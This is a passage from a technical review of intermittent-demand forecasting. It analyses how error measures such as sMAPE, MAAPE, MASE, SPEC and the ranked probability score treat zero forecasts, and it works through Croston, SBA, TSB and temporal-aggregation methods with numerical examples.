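Each of the four forecasts is best in at least one column, although all the scores come from the same known distribution. Only MSE rewards the forecast that gets total sales right. The forecast with the best sMAPE is 0 under one convention and 2, more than three times the average demand, under the others.

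### Why the best sMAPE forecast is a whole number

Kolassa's result that sMAPE always rewards whole-number forecasts for counts follows from the shape of the individual terms. For a month with an order of two units, the sMAPE term plotted against the logarithm of the forecast is zero at a forecast of 2. It rises on both sides, steeply at first and then more gently as it approaches its limit of 2, so the curve is concave on each side of its minimum.

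Between two neighboring possible order sizes, such as 2 and 3, the curves for all order sizes have this arched shape, and so does their average. An arch is lowest at one of its ends, so no forecast between 2 and 3 can beat both 2 and 3. In the running example, the average error in months with demand is 45% for a forecast of 1.5, 36% for 2 and 42% for 2.5. Months without demand add the same amount to the error of every positive forecast, so they do not affect the comparison. The best forecast is therefore always zero or one of the possible order sizes. If customers can buy a product only in packs of six, the best forecast is zero or a multiple of six.

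The mean of intermittent demand is rarely a whole number and often lies between zero and the smallest order. A forecast in that range receives the maximum sMAPE penalty in every month without demand and is too low in every month with demand.

### One correct model, two scores

Suppose a two-part model has correctly estimated the running example's probability of demand, 0.3, and the equal chances of its three sizes. Most software would multiply 0.3 by the average size of 2 and report 0.6, which scores 169% under convention (a). If the software reports the model's median instead, the forecast is 0 and the score is 60%. The fitted model is the same in both cases, so the 109-point difference comes entirely from the choice of which number to report.

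A program that forecasts zero for every product, without reading any data, also scores 60%. Under this measure, it ties with a perfect model that reports its median and beats one that reports its mean.

The zero-inflated model that Hewamalage and colleagues suggest for sMAPE therefore improves the score only if a further step turns its probabilities into exact zeros. In the running example, any method whose forecasts are always positive scores at least 140%, because it gets the maximum error in the 70% of months with no demand. If a published comparison gives 60% for a new model and 169% for exponential smoothing, the gap may mean only that the new model forecasts exact zeros. Readers can check this by adding a constant forecast of zero to the comparison.

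### What a forecast of zero means for stock

In the running example, a dealer who stocked according to the forecast with the best sMAPE or MAE would have nothing to sell to the customers who arrive in three months out of ten. *What Is the Best Point Forecast?* (Rostami-Tabar, 2026) calls this the "intermittent demand trap". It advises forecasters to ask first what decision the forecast is for, then work out which summary of demand that decision needs, and choose a matching error measure before fitting any model.

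Zero forecasts for individual products also don't add up to a good forecast of total demand. A company with 100 products like the running example sells about 60 units a month, but the best forecasts under absolute error sum to zero. If two such products sell independently, there is a 51% chance of at least one sale, so their combined demand has a median of 1 even though each product's median is 0. *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* (2022) points out that the means of individual products always sum to the mean of the total, while medians usually don't sum to its median. It recommends squared error for companies that need their product forecasts to match the forecast for the total.

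The mean also doesn't show how much stock large orders require. *Assessing predictive count data distributions* (Kolassa, 2016) compares two distributions that both have a mean of 0.4 and a median of 0. Demand exceeds three units in about 1 period in 1,300 under the first distribution and about 1 in 38 under the second.

Quantiles take such differences into account, but a low quantile can also be zero. In the running example, the 70% quantile is 0 because demand is zero with a probability of exactly 0.7. In a test of stock planning, *Accuracy Is Not Service* (2026) also found that using a 70% quantile set the target stock at zero for 60.8% of materials.

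Holding no stock is sometimes the cheapest policy. *All-zero forecasts for lumpy demand* compared five forecasting methods across several levels of demand variation and of ordering, holding and shortage costs. Forecasting zero throughout gave the lowest cost when demand was very lumpy. It also did so at medium lumpiness if shortages cost much more than holding stock. This is surprising, since a zero forecast would normally lead to more shortages, and it probably depends on how the study turned forecasts into orders. The method with the lowest forecast error did not necessarily have the lowest cost.

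## Which error measures can score forecasts of zero fairly?

Under sMAPE, a forecast of 0.01 in a month without demand scores as badly as a forecast of 10. A fairer measure would penalize the small miss only slightly, and it would not make zero the best forecast for a product that a company needs to keep in stock. Several proposed repairs reduce the penalty for small misses, but the best forecast under them is still zero or very close to it in the running example, where demand occurs in three months out of ten.

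### Adding a constant to sMAPE

The programmer Artur Suilin needed a version of sMAPE that could train a neural network for a forecasting competition. Ordinary sMAPE would give the network no better score for lowering its forecast from 1 to 0.1 when demand is zero. In notes titled *How it works*, Suilin changed the denominator:

2|y − f| / max(|y| + |f| + 0.1, 0.6)

When demand is zero, the denominator stays at 0.6 for any forecast up to 0.5, so the penalty grows in proportion to the forecast. A forecast of 0.01 scores 0.03 and a forecast of 0.1 scores 0.33. Larger forecasts soon approach the old maximum, and a forecast of 1 scores 1.82. When demand and forecast are both zero, the score is 0/0.6 = 0, so this case needs no special convention.

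Researchers have since used the formula to compare methods as well as to train them. *Recurrent Neural Networks for Time Series Forecasting* (2019) applies it to three datasets that contain zeros, and *Designing a double deep reinforcement learning selection tool for resilient demand prediction* (2026) uses it for data with values near zero. *An Adversarial Learning Approach to Irregular Time-Series Forecasting* (2024) instead keeps the ordinary terms and averages them only over periods in which demand or the forecast is positive, which is convention (c).

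In the running example, ordinary sMAPE under convention (a) gives a forecast of 0 an expected score of 60% and a forecast of 0.01 a score of 199%. Suilin's version gives them 57% and 58%, which removes the large gap between two nearly identical forecasts. However, a forecast of zero still gets the best score, and a forecast of the true mean, 0.6, scores 148%.

The constants also make the score depend on the unit of measurement. If a company forecasts 300 units and sells none, the term is 2.00 when the company records demand in single units and 1.00 when it records demand in thousands.

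Suilin mentions another option, the absolute difference between log(1 + y) and log(1 + f), where y is demand and f is the forecast. This error has no upper limit, and a forecast slightly above zero adds little error when demand is zero. But the logarithm keeps demands in the same order, so the forecast with the lowest expected error is still the median, which is zero whenever p is below one half.

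*Sparse-Proof sMAPE* (Smyl, 2025), part of a special feature on sMAPE in the journal Foresight, proposes another variant, msMAPE, for non-negative series that are sparse or have large values. In reply, *Know Your Errors!* (Kolassa, 2025) recommends simulating how any error measure behaves in a variety of situations before relying on it.

Every variant of sMAPE has the same trade-off. If multiplying both demand and forecast by 100 leaves a measure's terms unchanged, then when demand is zero, a forecast of 0.01 must score the same as a forecast of 1. The same reasoning applies to any other multiplier, so all positive forecasts must score the same. A measure can therefore give partial credit for forecasts near zero only if it uses some outside quantity to define a small miss. Suilin's constants do this, but they make the score depend on the unit of demand.

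### Turning the percentage error into an angle

Kim and Kim (2016), in *A new metric of absolute percentage error for intermittent demand forecasts*, proposed the mean arctangent absolute percentage error, or MAAPE. They treat the percentage error as the slope of a right triangle with sides |y − f| and |y|, and score the angle instead of the slope:

MAAPE = (1/n) Σ arctan(|yₜ − fₜ| / |yₜ|)

As demand approaches zero, the slope grows without limit, but the angle cannot exceed π/2, or about 1.57, so the measure avoids the infinite values of MAPE. However, in a month without demand, every positive forecast scores 1.57, no matter how small it is. If the forecast is also zero, the ratio is still 0/0.

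MAAPE favors zero forecasts even more strongly than sMAPE does. In any month with demand, a zero forecast has a percentage error of 100%, which MAAPE converts to an angle of π/4, half the maximum. If months where the forecast and demand are both zero score 0, the expected score of a zero forecast is pπ/4, where p is the probability of demand. A positive forecast has an expected score of at least (1 − p)π/2, even if it gets every order size right. Zero is therefore the best forecast whenever p is below two thirds, whereas the threshold for absolute error is one half.

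*A Symmetric Relative-Error Loss Function for Intermittent Multiscale Signal Modelling* (Vanegas Arias, Lensu and Ruiz Palacios, 2025) introduces a successor to MAAPE called SMASPE. It squares the percentage error before taking the arctangent, which makes the function smoother for training. It computes this error twice, once with demand and forecast measured from a lower bound and once from an upper bound, and adds the two results. With a lower bound of zero, the lower-bound term still jumps to 1.57 for any positive forecast in a month without demand. The paper also tests "loose" bounds, which extend the range by a tenth at each end. For the running example, with demands from 0 to 3, the loose bounds are −0.3 and 3.3.

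| Score when demand is zero | Forecast 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sMAPE, convention (a) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Suilin's sMAPE | 0 | 0.03 | 0.33 | 1.82 | 1.94 |
| MAAPE | 0/0 | 1.57 | 1.57 | 1.57 | 1.57 |
| SMASPE, loose bounds | 0 | 0.001 | 0.11 | 1.57 | 2.25 |

SMASPE with loose bounds gives the most credit for small misses. In the running example, the forecast with the lowest expected score is about 0.015 units, which is practically zero. The score depends heavily on the bounds. If the product had once sold 30 units instead of at most 3, the loose lower bound would be −3, and a forecast of 1 in a month without demand would score 0.11 instead of 1.57.

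Vanegas Arias and colleagues tested their measure, loose SMASPE, by using it to fit models to 6,000 series of weekly sales from five stores. Holt-Winters smoothing, a seasonal form of exponential smoothing, had an MAE of 232 when fitted with loose SMASPE and 231 when fitted with squared error. ARIMA, another standard model, had an MAE of 208 with loose SMASPE and 43 million with squared error. An average error of 43 million units means that some of the fitted models diverged, so the ARIMA result is evidence about numerical stability more than about forecasting zeros.

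### Dividing by the product's past changes

MASE and its squared counterpart RMSSE take their scale from the product's own history. Suppose the history runs from period 1 to T and the test covers the next h periods:

MASE = [(1/h) Σ |yₜ − fₜ|] / [(1/(T − 1)) Σ |yₜ − yₜ₋₁|]

RMSSE = √( [(1/h) Σ (yₜ − fₜ)²] / [(1/(T − 1)) Σ (yₜ − yₜ₋₁)²] )

The upper sums cover the test periods and the lower sums cover the history. For the pump seal, the average absolute change from month to month is 14/11 = 1.27 seals, and the average squared change is 32/11 = 2.91. If the next year's orders repeated the first year's, three constant forecasts would score as follows.

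| Forecast for the pump seal | MASE | RMSSE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 every month | **0.52** | 0.72 |
| 0.67 every month | 0.70 | **0.60** |
| 2 every month | 1.18 | 0.99 |

MASE and RMSSE need no special rule for periods when both the forecast and demand are zero, and a forecast of 0.01 in a month without demand adds almost nothing to either score. Changing the unit of demand doesn't affect them, because the historical errors they divide by change by the same factor. MASE favors forecasts of the median, which is often zero, while RMSSE favors forecasts of the mean.

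Even a perfect forecast of the mean has a high RMSSE when demand is intermittent. If months are independent, as in the running example, the squared change from one month to the next averages twice the variance. With a long history, forecasting the true mean then gives an RMSSE of √(1/2) ≈ 0.71, and forecasting zero gives 0.82. Because the gap is only 0.11, a difference of a few hundredths between two methods can be a substantial share of the possible improvement over forecasting zero.

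Because MASE scales errors by a product's history, two products with the same forecasts and the same demand in the test period get different MASEs if their earlier demand differed. Prestwich and colleagues attribute this objection to Kolassa and Schütz. A product with no past sales has a divisor of zero and gets no score. *Error measures* adds that forecasters often compute the divisor from the test period by mistake, and that a MASE above 1 does not prove a method is worse than the naive one, because the divisor is based on forecasts one period ahead, while the forecasts under test may look much further ahead.

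These are smaller problems than those of MAPE, which Ebrahim and El-Kotory could not calculate for any of their intermittent series.

### Comparing forecasts with average demand

More radically, Prestwich and colleagues argue that a score should compare the forecast with the average rate of demand instead of with one month's noisy sales, because smoothing methods estimate that average. They replace the error yₜ − fₜ with mₜ − fₜ, where mₜ is the mean of the process that generates demand. Every existing measure then has a mean-based version, such as mMAE or mMSE.

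In the running example the mean is always 0.6, so a forecast of 0.6 has an mMAE of 0 and a forecast of 0 has an mMAE of 0.6. The ordinary MAE ranks the zero forecast as the better of the two. Mean-based percentage errors are also defined in months without demand, because they divide by the mean. In the simulation with one-unit orders in about a fifth of periods, the corrected Croston method had an mMAE of 0.03, simple exponential smoothing 0.07 and the zero forecast 0.20.

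The case for these measures depends on an assumption about which methods are good. Prestwich and colleagues take it as an axiom that the corrected Croston method is better than exponential smoothing, which is better than forecasting zero, and they reject any measure that ranks the three differently. They acknowledge that other researchers may reasonably disagree.

One of their simulations shows why the axiom matters. A product sells either one unit or none each period, with a 30% chance of switching between the two, so sales come in streaks. MSE ranks exponential smoothing (0.245) ahead of the corrected Croston method (0.264), which they count as a failure of MSE. But a good forecast should react to these streaks, as exponential smoothing does. A forecaster who knew the process would predict 0.7 after a sale and 0.3 after a period without one, for an MSE of 0.21. The simulation's mMSE measures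 forecasts against the long-run mean of 0.5, so this ideal forecaster would score 0.04, worse than both exponential smoothing (0.028) and the corrected Croston method (0.013).

The problem disappears if mₜ is the mean given everything known before period t. MSE and mMSE then differ on average only by the variance of demand, so they rank forecasts the same way in a long test. mMSE would need fewer periods to show the ranking, because it leaves out the random variation of demand around its mean.

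Nobody observes mₜ in real data. Prestwich and colleagues suggest estimating it from the whole series, a moving window or a fitted trend, but each choice is a model of demand. They tested the approach on 24 months of data for each of 8,727 spare parts from an Irish inventory company. At first, the mean-based measures often ranked exponential smoothing above the corrected Croston method. They traced this to parts whose average demand had changed between the two years, so they discarded every series with more than a threefold change. That left 2,202 parts, about a quarter of the set, and removed the products for which adapting to change matters most.

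Even on those 2,202 parts, how the mean was estimated affected the rankings. With a fixed mean, one of the three mean-based measures still ranked exponential smoothing first, while with a linear trend all three ranked the corrected Croston method first. An ordinary squared-error measure gave the preferred ranking without any estimate of the mean.

### Charging for stock and shortages

A company could instead score a forecast by the costs it would cause. Martin, Spitzer and Kühl (2020), in *A New Metric for Lumpy and Intermittent Demand Forecasts*, do this with a measure called SPEC, for stock-keeping-oriented prediction error costs. They imagine a warehouse that receives the forecast amount in each period and ships whatever customers order. Units left over cost α₂ each and missing units cost α₁ each. With Yₜ for total demand up to period t and Fₜ for the total of the forecasts:

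SPEC = (1/n) Σₜ Σᵢ≤ₜ (t − i + 1) × max[0, α₁ min(yᵢ, Yᵢ − Fₜ), α₂ min(fᵢ, Fᵢ − Yₜ)]

The factor t − i + 1 makes the penalty grow with time. A unit that is missing for three periods adds a penalty of α₁ in the first period, 2α₁ in the second and 3α₁ in the third.

SPEC treats a forecast that is slightly early as a small error. In an example from the paper, customers order eight units in one period. Two models forecast this demand one period early, but model A forecasts all eight units and model B only four. A's MAE is higher (1.14 against 0.86) because MAE counts the mistimed units twice. When a missing unit costs three times as much as a stored one, A's SPEC is 0.14 and B's is 2.00, because B leaves customers waiting.

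The next table applies SPEC to the pump seal, starting with an empty warehouse and with α₁ and α₂ adding up to 1.

| Forecast for the pump seal | SPEC, missing unit costs three times as much | SPEC, equal costs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 every month | 10.19 | 6.79 |
| 0.67 every month | 0.42 | 0.85 |
| 2 every month | 8.40 | 16.79 |
| 2 in months with orders, 0 otherwise | 0.06 | 0.13 |

SPEC gives a low error to forecasts that predict when orders will come and a high error to a forecast of zero all year. The constant forecast of 0.67 scores well because its deliveries build up in time for each order. A forecast of zero would beat it only if storing a seal cost more than eight times as much as missing a sale.

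Of the other two constant forecasts, 2 every month scores better than 0 only if a missing seal is assumed to cost more than about two and a half times as much as a stored one. The length of the test also affects the score, because a shortage keeps adding to it until a later delivery fills the shortage or the test ends. Martin and colleagues respond that a company can express the cost of an emergency delivery through α₁. Doubling every demand and forecast doubles the score, although they list SPEC as independent of scale.

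For naive forecasts of car parts, SPEC had a correlation of 0.96 with estimated actual costs, and MAE had a correlation of about zero. SPEC's high correlation is unsurprising because the estimates covered the costs of wrong forecasts, which SPEC is designed to add up. The imaginary warehouse differs from most real ones, since companies hold safety stock and rarely order exactly the forecast amount. SPEC also omits ordering costs, which were part of the study that found all-zero forecasts cheapest for very lumpy demand.

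### Scoring quantiles and whole distributions

The quantile loss, or pinball loss, asks for less detail about costs. It scores a forecast q of the quantile at level τ:

τ(y − q) if demand is at least q

(1 − τ)(q − y) if demand is below q

At τ = 0.95, each unit by which demand exceeds the forecast adds 0.95 to the loss, and each unit by which it falls short adds 0.05, a ratio of 19 to 1. The true 95% quantile has the lowest expected loss. In the running example, that quantile is 3 units and its expected loss is 0.12, compared with 0.17 for a forecast of 2, 0.42 for the mean of 0.6 and 0.57 for a forecast of zero.

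At τ = 0.5 the quantile loss is half the absolute error, and zero is again the best forecast. In general, zero has the lowest expected loss when the probability of no demand is at least τ. By choosing τ, the company therefore decides how likely zero demand must be for zero to be the best forecast. A small error in a month without demand always adds little to the loss. The M5 competition used a scaled version of this loss to combine results for products with different sales volumes.

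A score for the whole predictive distribution doesn't require the company to choose a level. For counts, the ranked probability score compares the forecast probability of "k units or fewer" with what happened, for every k:

RPS = Σₖ (P(k) − 1[y ≤ k])²

P(k) is the forecast probability that demand is k or less, and 1[y ≤ k] equals 1 if actual demand y is k or less and 0 otherwise. The running example has P(0) = 0.7, P(1) = 0.8 and P(2) = 0.9. A month without demand scores 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.14, and a month with an order for three units scores 0.7² + 0.8² + 0.9² = 1.94. The expected score is 0.46.

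No distribution has a lower expected score than the true one, which makes the RPS a "proper scoring rule". Wrong probabilities add the squared error of each P(k) to the expected score. The next table shows the effect of misjudging the probability of zero, with the remaining probability split equally among 1, 2 and 3 units.

| Forecast probability of zero | Expected RPS |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.52 |
| 0.7 (correct) | 0.46 |
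| 0.9 | 0.52 |
| 1 (certain of no demand) | 0.60 |

The last row equals the MAE of a zero forecast because the RPS of a single-number forecast is its absolute error. No other single number has a lower MAE than zero, but a forecaster who gives the correct 70% chance of zero gets a better RPS than one who is certain of zero. Kolassa recommends proper scoring rules for counts and used them in 2016 to compare models of daily retail sales. According to *Error measures*, their drawback is that they are abstract and hard to interpret.

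The RPS is also not very sensitive to errors in forecasting rare large orders. If a model gets everything right except that it predicts orders for two units where customers will order three, its expected RPS rises only from 0.46 to 0.47. But its 95% quantile falls from 3 to 2, and the quantile loss at that level rises by 42%.

A company that knows how it will use a forecast can therefore choose a point measure to match. RMSSE suits a budget, which needs the mean, and the quantile loss suits a stock level with a known service target. If several decisions depend on the same model, or nobody has set a target yet, the company can use the RPS, which rewards a well-judged probability of zero. The RPS is barely sensitive to large orders, but the quantile loss at a high level can check how well the model forecasts them.

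## How do smoothing methods separate the occurrence of demand from its size?

Croston published the first two-part method in 1972 to fix a problem in stock control. Armstrong proposed sMAPE in 1985, so Croston did not design the method with sMAPE's scoring of zeros in mind.

The problem was that simple exponential smoothing forecasts too much just after a sale, when many companies reorder. Syntetos (2001), in *Forecasting of Intermittent Demand*, a doctoral thesis, sets out the size of the error. If demand is equally likely in every period and q is the average interval between demands, the forecast just after a sale is too high by an average proportion of

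α(q − 1)

With a smoothing constant α of 0.2, the forecast at the time of reordering is 40% too high for a part that sells every three months on average, and 180% too high for one that sells every ten months on average. The error is smaller when orders arrive at fixed intervals, but Croston warned that even then a company may hold up to twice the stock it needs.

Simple exponential smoothing's bias just after a demand matters less to a company that reviews its stock on fixed dates. Such a company uses the forecasts from all periods, which are right on average. Syntetos therefore judges each method twice, once over all periods and once only at "issue points", the moments just after a demand.

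### Croston's method

Croston smooths the sizes of orders and the intervals between them as two separate series. Let Z be the estimated size and Q the estimated interval. When an order for y units arrives, q periods after the previous one, the forecaster updates both:

new Z = (1 − α) × old Z + αy

new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + αq

forecast = Z / Q

In a period without demand, nothing changes.

Suppose demand over ten months is 0, 0, 3, 0, 0, 0, 2, 0, 0, 0, with a starting size Z of 2, a starting interval Q of 3 and α = 0.2. The first forecast is Z/Q = 2/3 = 0.667. The order for three units in month 3 raises Z to 2.2. It arrives after three months, which matches Q, so Q stays at 3 and the forecast rises to 0.733. The order for two units in month 7 lowers Z to 2.16, and because it arrives after four months, Q rises to 3.2. The forecast falls to 2.16/3.2 = 0.675 and stays there through month 10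 because there are no more orders.

If a product sells in every period, the interval is always 1 and the method becomes simple exponential smoothing, so a company can use it for its whole product range. This only works if the interval includes the period in which the order arrives. *Count data and intermittent demand* describes the second series as the number of empty periods between orders, which is one fewer. For the pump seal, with an average size of 2 and an average interval of 3, that count would give a forecast of 2/2 = 1 seal a month instead of 2/3, or about 0.67. For a product that sells every month, it would mean dividing by zero.

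The two estimates are also useful separately. Under Croston's reordering rule, the company raises its stock to Z, the expected size of the next order, plus a safety margin, without using the ratio Z/Q.

Croston justified the method by assuming that demand is equally likely in every period and that order sizes all come from one distribution. *Intermittent Demand Forecasting with Renewal Processes* objects that a forecaster who believed this should take plain averages of all past sizes and intervals, because under these assumptions old orders are as informative as new ones. Babai, Syntetos and Teunter (2014), in *Intermittent demand forecasting*, reply that for a part with a few orders a year, it would take about ten years of history to tell whether average demand was changing. Giving more weight to recent orders protects against changes that nobody can detect yet. This is a sensible precaution,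 but it makes forecasts for products with stable demand move with every order for no reason.

Croston also assumed that sizes and intervals are unrelated, but a 1994 study by Willemain and others found correlations between them in industrial data. The same study did much to revive Croston's method. Svetunkov and Sroginis write that academics had neglected it for more than 20 years. Commercial packages such as SAP and Forecast Pro now include it.

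### The bias from dividing by an estimate

Syntetos and Boylan (2001), in *On the bias of intermittent demand estimates*, found a mistake in the derivation that had led Croston to believe his forecasts were right on average. He had treated the average of a ratio as the ratio of the averages.

Suppose the estimated interval between demands is 2 periods half the time and 4 periods the other half. The average estimate is 3, which suggests that demand occurs in 1/3 of periods. But the forecaster divides by the estimate each time, and the average of 1/2 and 1/4 is 3/8, or 12.5% more than 1/3. Underestimating the interval raises the forecast by more than overestimating it by the same amount lowers it.

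The bias is largest when α is 1 and the forecast therefore depends only on the latest order. Syntetos gives the example of a product with an average order size of 6 and an average interval of 3 periods. True demand averages 2 units per period, but Croston's forecasts average 3.295, or 65% too high.

For smaller values of α, a standard approximation for the average of a reciprocal gives

average of 1/Q ≈ 1/q + (variance of Q) / q³

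If demand is equally likely in every period, single intervals have a variance of q(q − 1), and smoothing multiplies this by α/(2 − α). With μ for the average order size, the result is

average forecast ≈ (μ/q) × [1 + (α/(2 − α)) × (1 − 1/q)]

The first factor is the true average demand and the bracket is the bias. At α = 0.2, Croston's forecasts are 7.4% too high when the average interval is 3, and less than 11.1% too high however rare the demand. In simulations with α up to 0.2, Syntetos found that the formula matched the actual bias to within about 0.2% of average demand. The bias is much smaller than the 40% by which simple exponential smoothing overshoots after a sale, but it also affects forecasts used at fixed review dates, where simple exponential smoothing is unbiased.

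When intervals are long, 1/q is close to zero and the bracket is close to 2/(2 − α). Multiplying the forecast by the reciprocal of that number cancels most of the bias:

forecast = (1 − α/2) × Z / Q

Forecasters call this the Syntetos-Boylan approximation, or SBA. The cut-offs of 1.32 and 0.49 are for choosing between this "corrected version" of Croston's method and the original. Syntetos and Boylan (2005) tested it on 3,000 series from the car industry in *The accuracy of intermittent demand estimates*. A year later, in *Comments on the attribution of an intermittent demand estimator*, they pointed out that a commentary had credited it to other researchers. If a company smooths sizes and intervals with different constants, the correction uses the α for the intervals, because the bias comes from dividing by the interval. In the ten-month series, the correction turns 0.675 into 0.9 × 0.675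 = 0.608.

Because it ignores 1/q, the correction goes slightly too far, most of all for products that sell often. At an average interval of 3 the corrected forecasts are about 3.3% too low. For a product that sells every month they are 10% too low, since Croston's method had no bias there to correct. Syntetos also derived a version that keeps the missing term:

forecast = (1 − α/2) × Z / (Q − α/2)

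This gives 0.627 for the ten-month series and leaves forecasts for steady sellers unchanged. However, its forecasts have a higher variance, a drawback that Prestwich, Tarim and colleagues (2014) mention in *Intermittency and Obsolescence*. The simpler correction avoids the higher variance but has a small bias.

### Updating the probability of demand every period

Teunter, Syntetos and Babai (2011), in *Intermittent demand*, replaced the interval with its reciprocal, the probability of demand. An interval is only known once the next order arrives, but a forecaster can tell at the end of every period whether demand occurred. The Teunter-Syntetos-Babai method, or TSB, therefore updates the estimated probability P every period, using the occurrence o (1 with demand, 0 without) and its own smoothing constant β:

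new P = (1 − β) × old P + βo

forecast = P × Z

The size estimate Z changes only when an order arrives, as in Croston's method. The forecast is the product of the two estimates, which avoids the bias caused by dividing by the estimated interval between orders.

In the ten-month series, with β = 0.2 and a starting probability of 1/3, two months without demand reduce P to 0.267 and then 0.213. The order in month 3 raises P to 0.8 × 0.213 + 0.2 = 0.371. Multiplying this by the new size estimate of 2.2 gives a forecast of 0.815. The table shows the forecasts after each month, with simple exponential smoothing (also at α = 0.2) for comparison.

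| After month | Demand | Simple smoothing | Croston | SBA | TSB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.600 | 0.667 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.533 | 0.667 | 0.600 | 0.533 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.427 | 0.667 | 0.600 | 0.427 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.941 | 0.733 | 0.660 | 0.815 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.753 | 0.733 | 0.660 | 0.652 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.602 | 0.733 | 0.660 | 0.522 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.482 | 0.733 | 0.660 | 0.418 |
| 7 | 2 | 0.786 | 0.675 | 0.608 | 0.760 |
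| 8 | 0 | 0.628 | 0.675 | 0.608 | 0.608 |
| 9 | 0 | 0.503 | 0.675 | 0.608 | 0.486 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.402 | 0.675 | 0.608 | 0.389 |

All three two-part methods end with the same estimated order size, 2.16, and differ only in how they treat occurrence. Croston's interval of 3.2 months corresponds to a probability of 0.31, while the TSB estimate has fallen to 0.18.

The TSB column has the same saw-tooth shape as simple exponential smoothing. Babai, Syntetos and Teunter acknowledge that TSB is unbiased over all periods but biased at issue points. At these points an order has just raised P, so the forecast is too high by an average proportion of β(q − 1), the same formula as for simple exponential smoothing. A company that reorders after each sale would therefore still have the error that Croston set out to remove.

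A smaller β reduces the problem. Teunter and his co-authors advise a lower constant for the probability than for the size. Over a long run, TSB updates P about q times as often as Croston's method updates its interval, so the two methods react at about the same speed if β = α/q. In the ten-month series, that means β = 0.2/3 = 0.067. The average excess after a sale then drops from 40% to 13%, and the forecast after month 10 is 0.567 instead of 0.389. Much of the gap between TSB and the other methods in the table comes from giving all of them the same constant.

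### Products that stop selling

Croston's method and SBA change their forecasts only when an order arrives, so if customers stop buying a product for good, the last forecast never changes. If the product in the table never sells again, Croston's monthly forecasts for the next two years add up to 16 units and SBA's to 15. TSB's add up to 2 units with β = 0.2, or 7 with β = 0.067, and each monthly forecast is smaller than the one before.

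Companies hold a lot of stock of this kind. Teunter and colleagues cite a large petrochemical company where 54% of the parts in stock had had no demand for five years, and a 1999 report that 18% of the US Department of Defense's spare parts, worth $1.5 billion, had no demand at all. With thousands of slow-moving parts, nobody checks each one by hand, so a forecast that falls automatically helps managers find the parts they should stop stocking. Teunter and colleagues admit that simple exponential smoothing does this too, but they argue for TSB because it also estimates the probability of demand and the order size separately, which better stock-control models need.

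A falling forecast is an improvement only if the product is going out of use, and a short run of zeros is weak evidence of that. When demand occurs in one month out of three, three empty months in a row have a probability of 30%. In the table, three such months cut the TSB forecast almost in half, from 0.760 to 0.389. Twelve empty months would be much stronger evidence, with a probability below 1%. A company that wants to react to twelve empty months but not to three needs a small β, and will therefore notice obsolete products later.

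Prestwich and colleagues know of an inventory company that used Croston's method and simply forced the forecast to zero after a certain number of periods without demand. They propose a smoother version of the same idea. Between orders, they multiply Croston's forecast by

1 − βτ / (2Q), or by 0 if this is negative

where τ is the number of periods since the last order. The forecast then falls in a straight line. In the ten-month series with β = 0.2, it would be 0.612 after month 10 and would reach exactly zero in the 32nd month after the last order, where it would stay until somebody bought the product again. TSB forecasts come ever closer to zero but do not get there. In simulations by Prestwich and colleagues, neither method was better throughout: TSB did best when demand faded gradually, and the linear version won on two of three error measures when demand stopped suddenly.

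### Why the forecasts are almost never zero

Kourentzes (2014), in *On Intermittent Demand Model Optimisation and Selection*, calls the output of Croston's method and its variants a "demand rate". A forecast of 0.1 means one unit over ten periods, not that a customer will buy a tenth of a unit next month. *Count data and intermittent demand* gives the example of a single client who uses the product steadily but orders it in batches to save on delivery costs. The rate estimates the client's steady use but not when the next batch will be due.

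Such a rate is positive as long as the product has any sales history. Order sizes are positive, so Z is positive, and Q is always finite. In TSB, each period without demand multiplies P by 1 − β, so P never reaches zero unless β is 1. With both constants set to 1, TSB becomes the naive method, which forecasts zero after every period without demand, but nobody would choose those settings to estimate a rate.

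These methods therefore get the maximum sMAPE of 200% in each of the eight months with no demand, so none can average below 160% over the ten-month series. The next table shows each month's score, comparing demand with the forecast made one month earlier.

| Method | sMAPE over the ten months |
|---|---|
| Croston | 182% |
| SBA | 183% |
| Simple smoothing | 187% |
| TSB | 188% |
| Zero every month, both-zero periods count as perfect | 40% |
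| Zero every month, both-zero periods left out | 200% |

Croston's original method has the best sMAPE of the smoothing methods because its forecasts were the highest just before the two orders. When a positive forecast is below the smallest order, lowering it worsens sMAPE in months with demand and leaves it at 200% in months without, so correcting an upward bias makes the score worse. TSB's score also doesn't improve as the method adapts to a product that has stopped selling. The linear method would score 200% a month until its forecast reached zero, and 0% after that if the scorer counts months with zero forecast and zero demand as perfect.

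Kourentzes argues that comparing a rate with demand in a single period is meaningless because the two have different units, and proposes comparing it with average demand over time, as mean-based error measures do. The objection is well founded for absolute error and sMAPE, but too strong for squared error, because the mean that a rate estimates is the forecast that minimizes expected squared error.

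A forecaster who wants these methods to forecast zeros has to add their own rule. The methods also give no probabilities for different amounts of demand, as Damato, Zambon and colleagues (2026) point out in *fable.intermittent*. Their software package collects ten published methods that do give these probabilities, four of which still use Croston's split into occurrence and size.

### Removing zeros with longer periods

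Another approach is to lengthen the periods until few or none of them are empty. The aggregate-disaggregate intermittent demand approach, ADIDA for short, dates from 2011. Sanguri, Patra and colleagues (2023), in *Intermittent demand, inventory obsolescence, and temporal aggregation forecasts*, describe its three steps:

1. Divide the history into blocks of k periods that do not overlap, and add up the demand in each. If the history does not divide evenly, drop the oldest periods.
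2. Forecast the total for the next block with any suitable method.
3. Divide that forecast by k to get a forecast for each original period.

With k = 5, the ten-month series becomes two five-month blocks with demands of 3 and 2, which removes all eight zeros. The blocks average 2.5 units, or 0.5 a month. Ordinary methods work on such totals, and a company that has to order five months ahead can use the block forecast directly.

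Grouping demand into blocks of k months leaves fewer observations. Six years of monthly data become six observations when k is 12. In *Forecast Combinations for Intermittent Demand*, Petropoulos and Kourentzes (2015) excluded 1,190 of 5,000 Royal Air Force spare parts because they had fewer than four non-zero demands at some block length. There is also no known rule for choosing k. Earlier research on the same parts found that blocks of about eight months gave the best forecasts, but did not show that this would hold for other data.

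Petropoulos and Kourentzes avoid choosing a single block length by forecasting at every length from one month to twelve, converting each forecast to a monthly figure and averaging the results. This approach, the intermittent multiple aggregation prediction algorithm (IMAPA), can use a different method at each length, such as SBA for single months and simple exponential smoothing for long blocks with few zeros.

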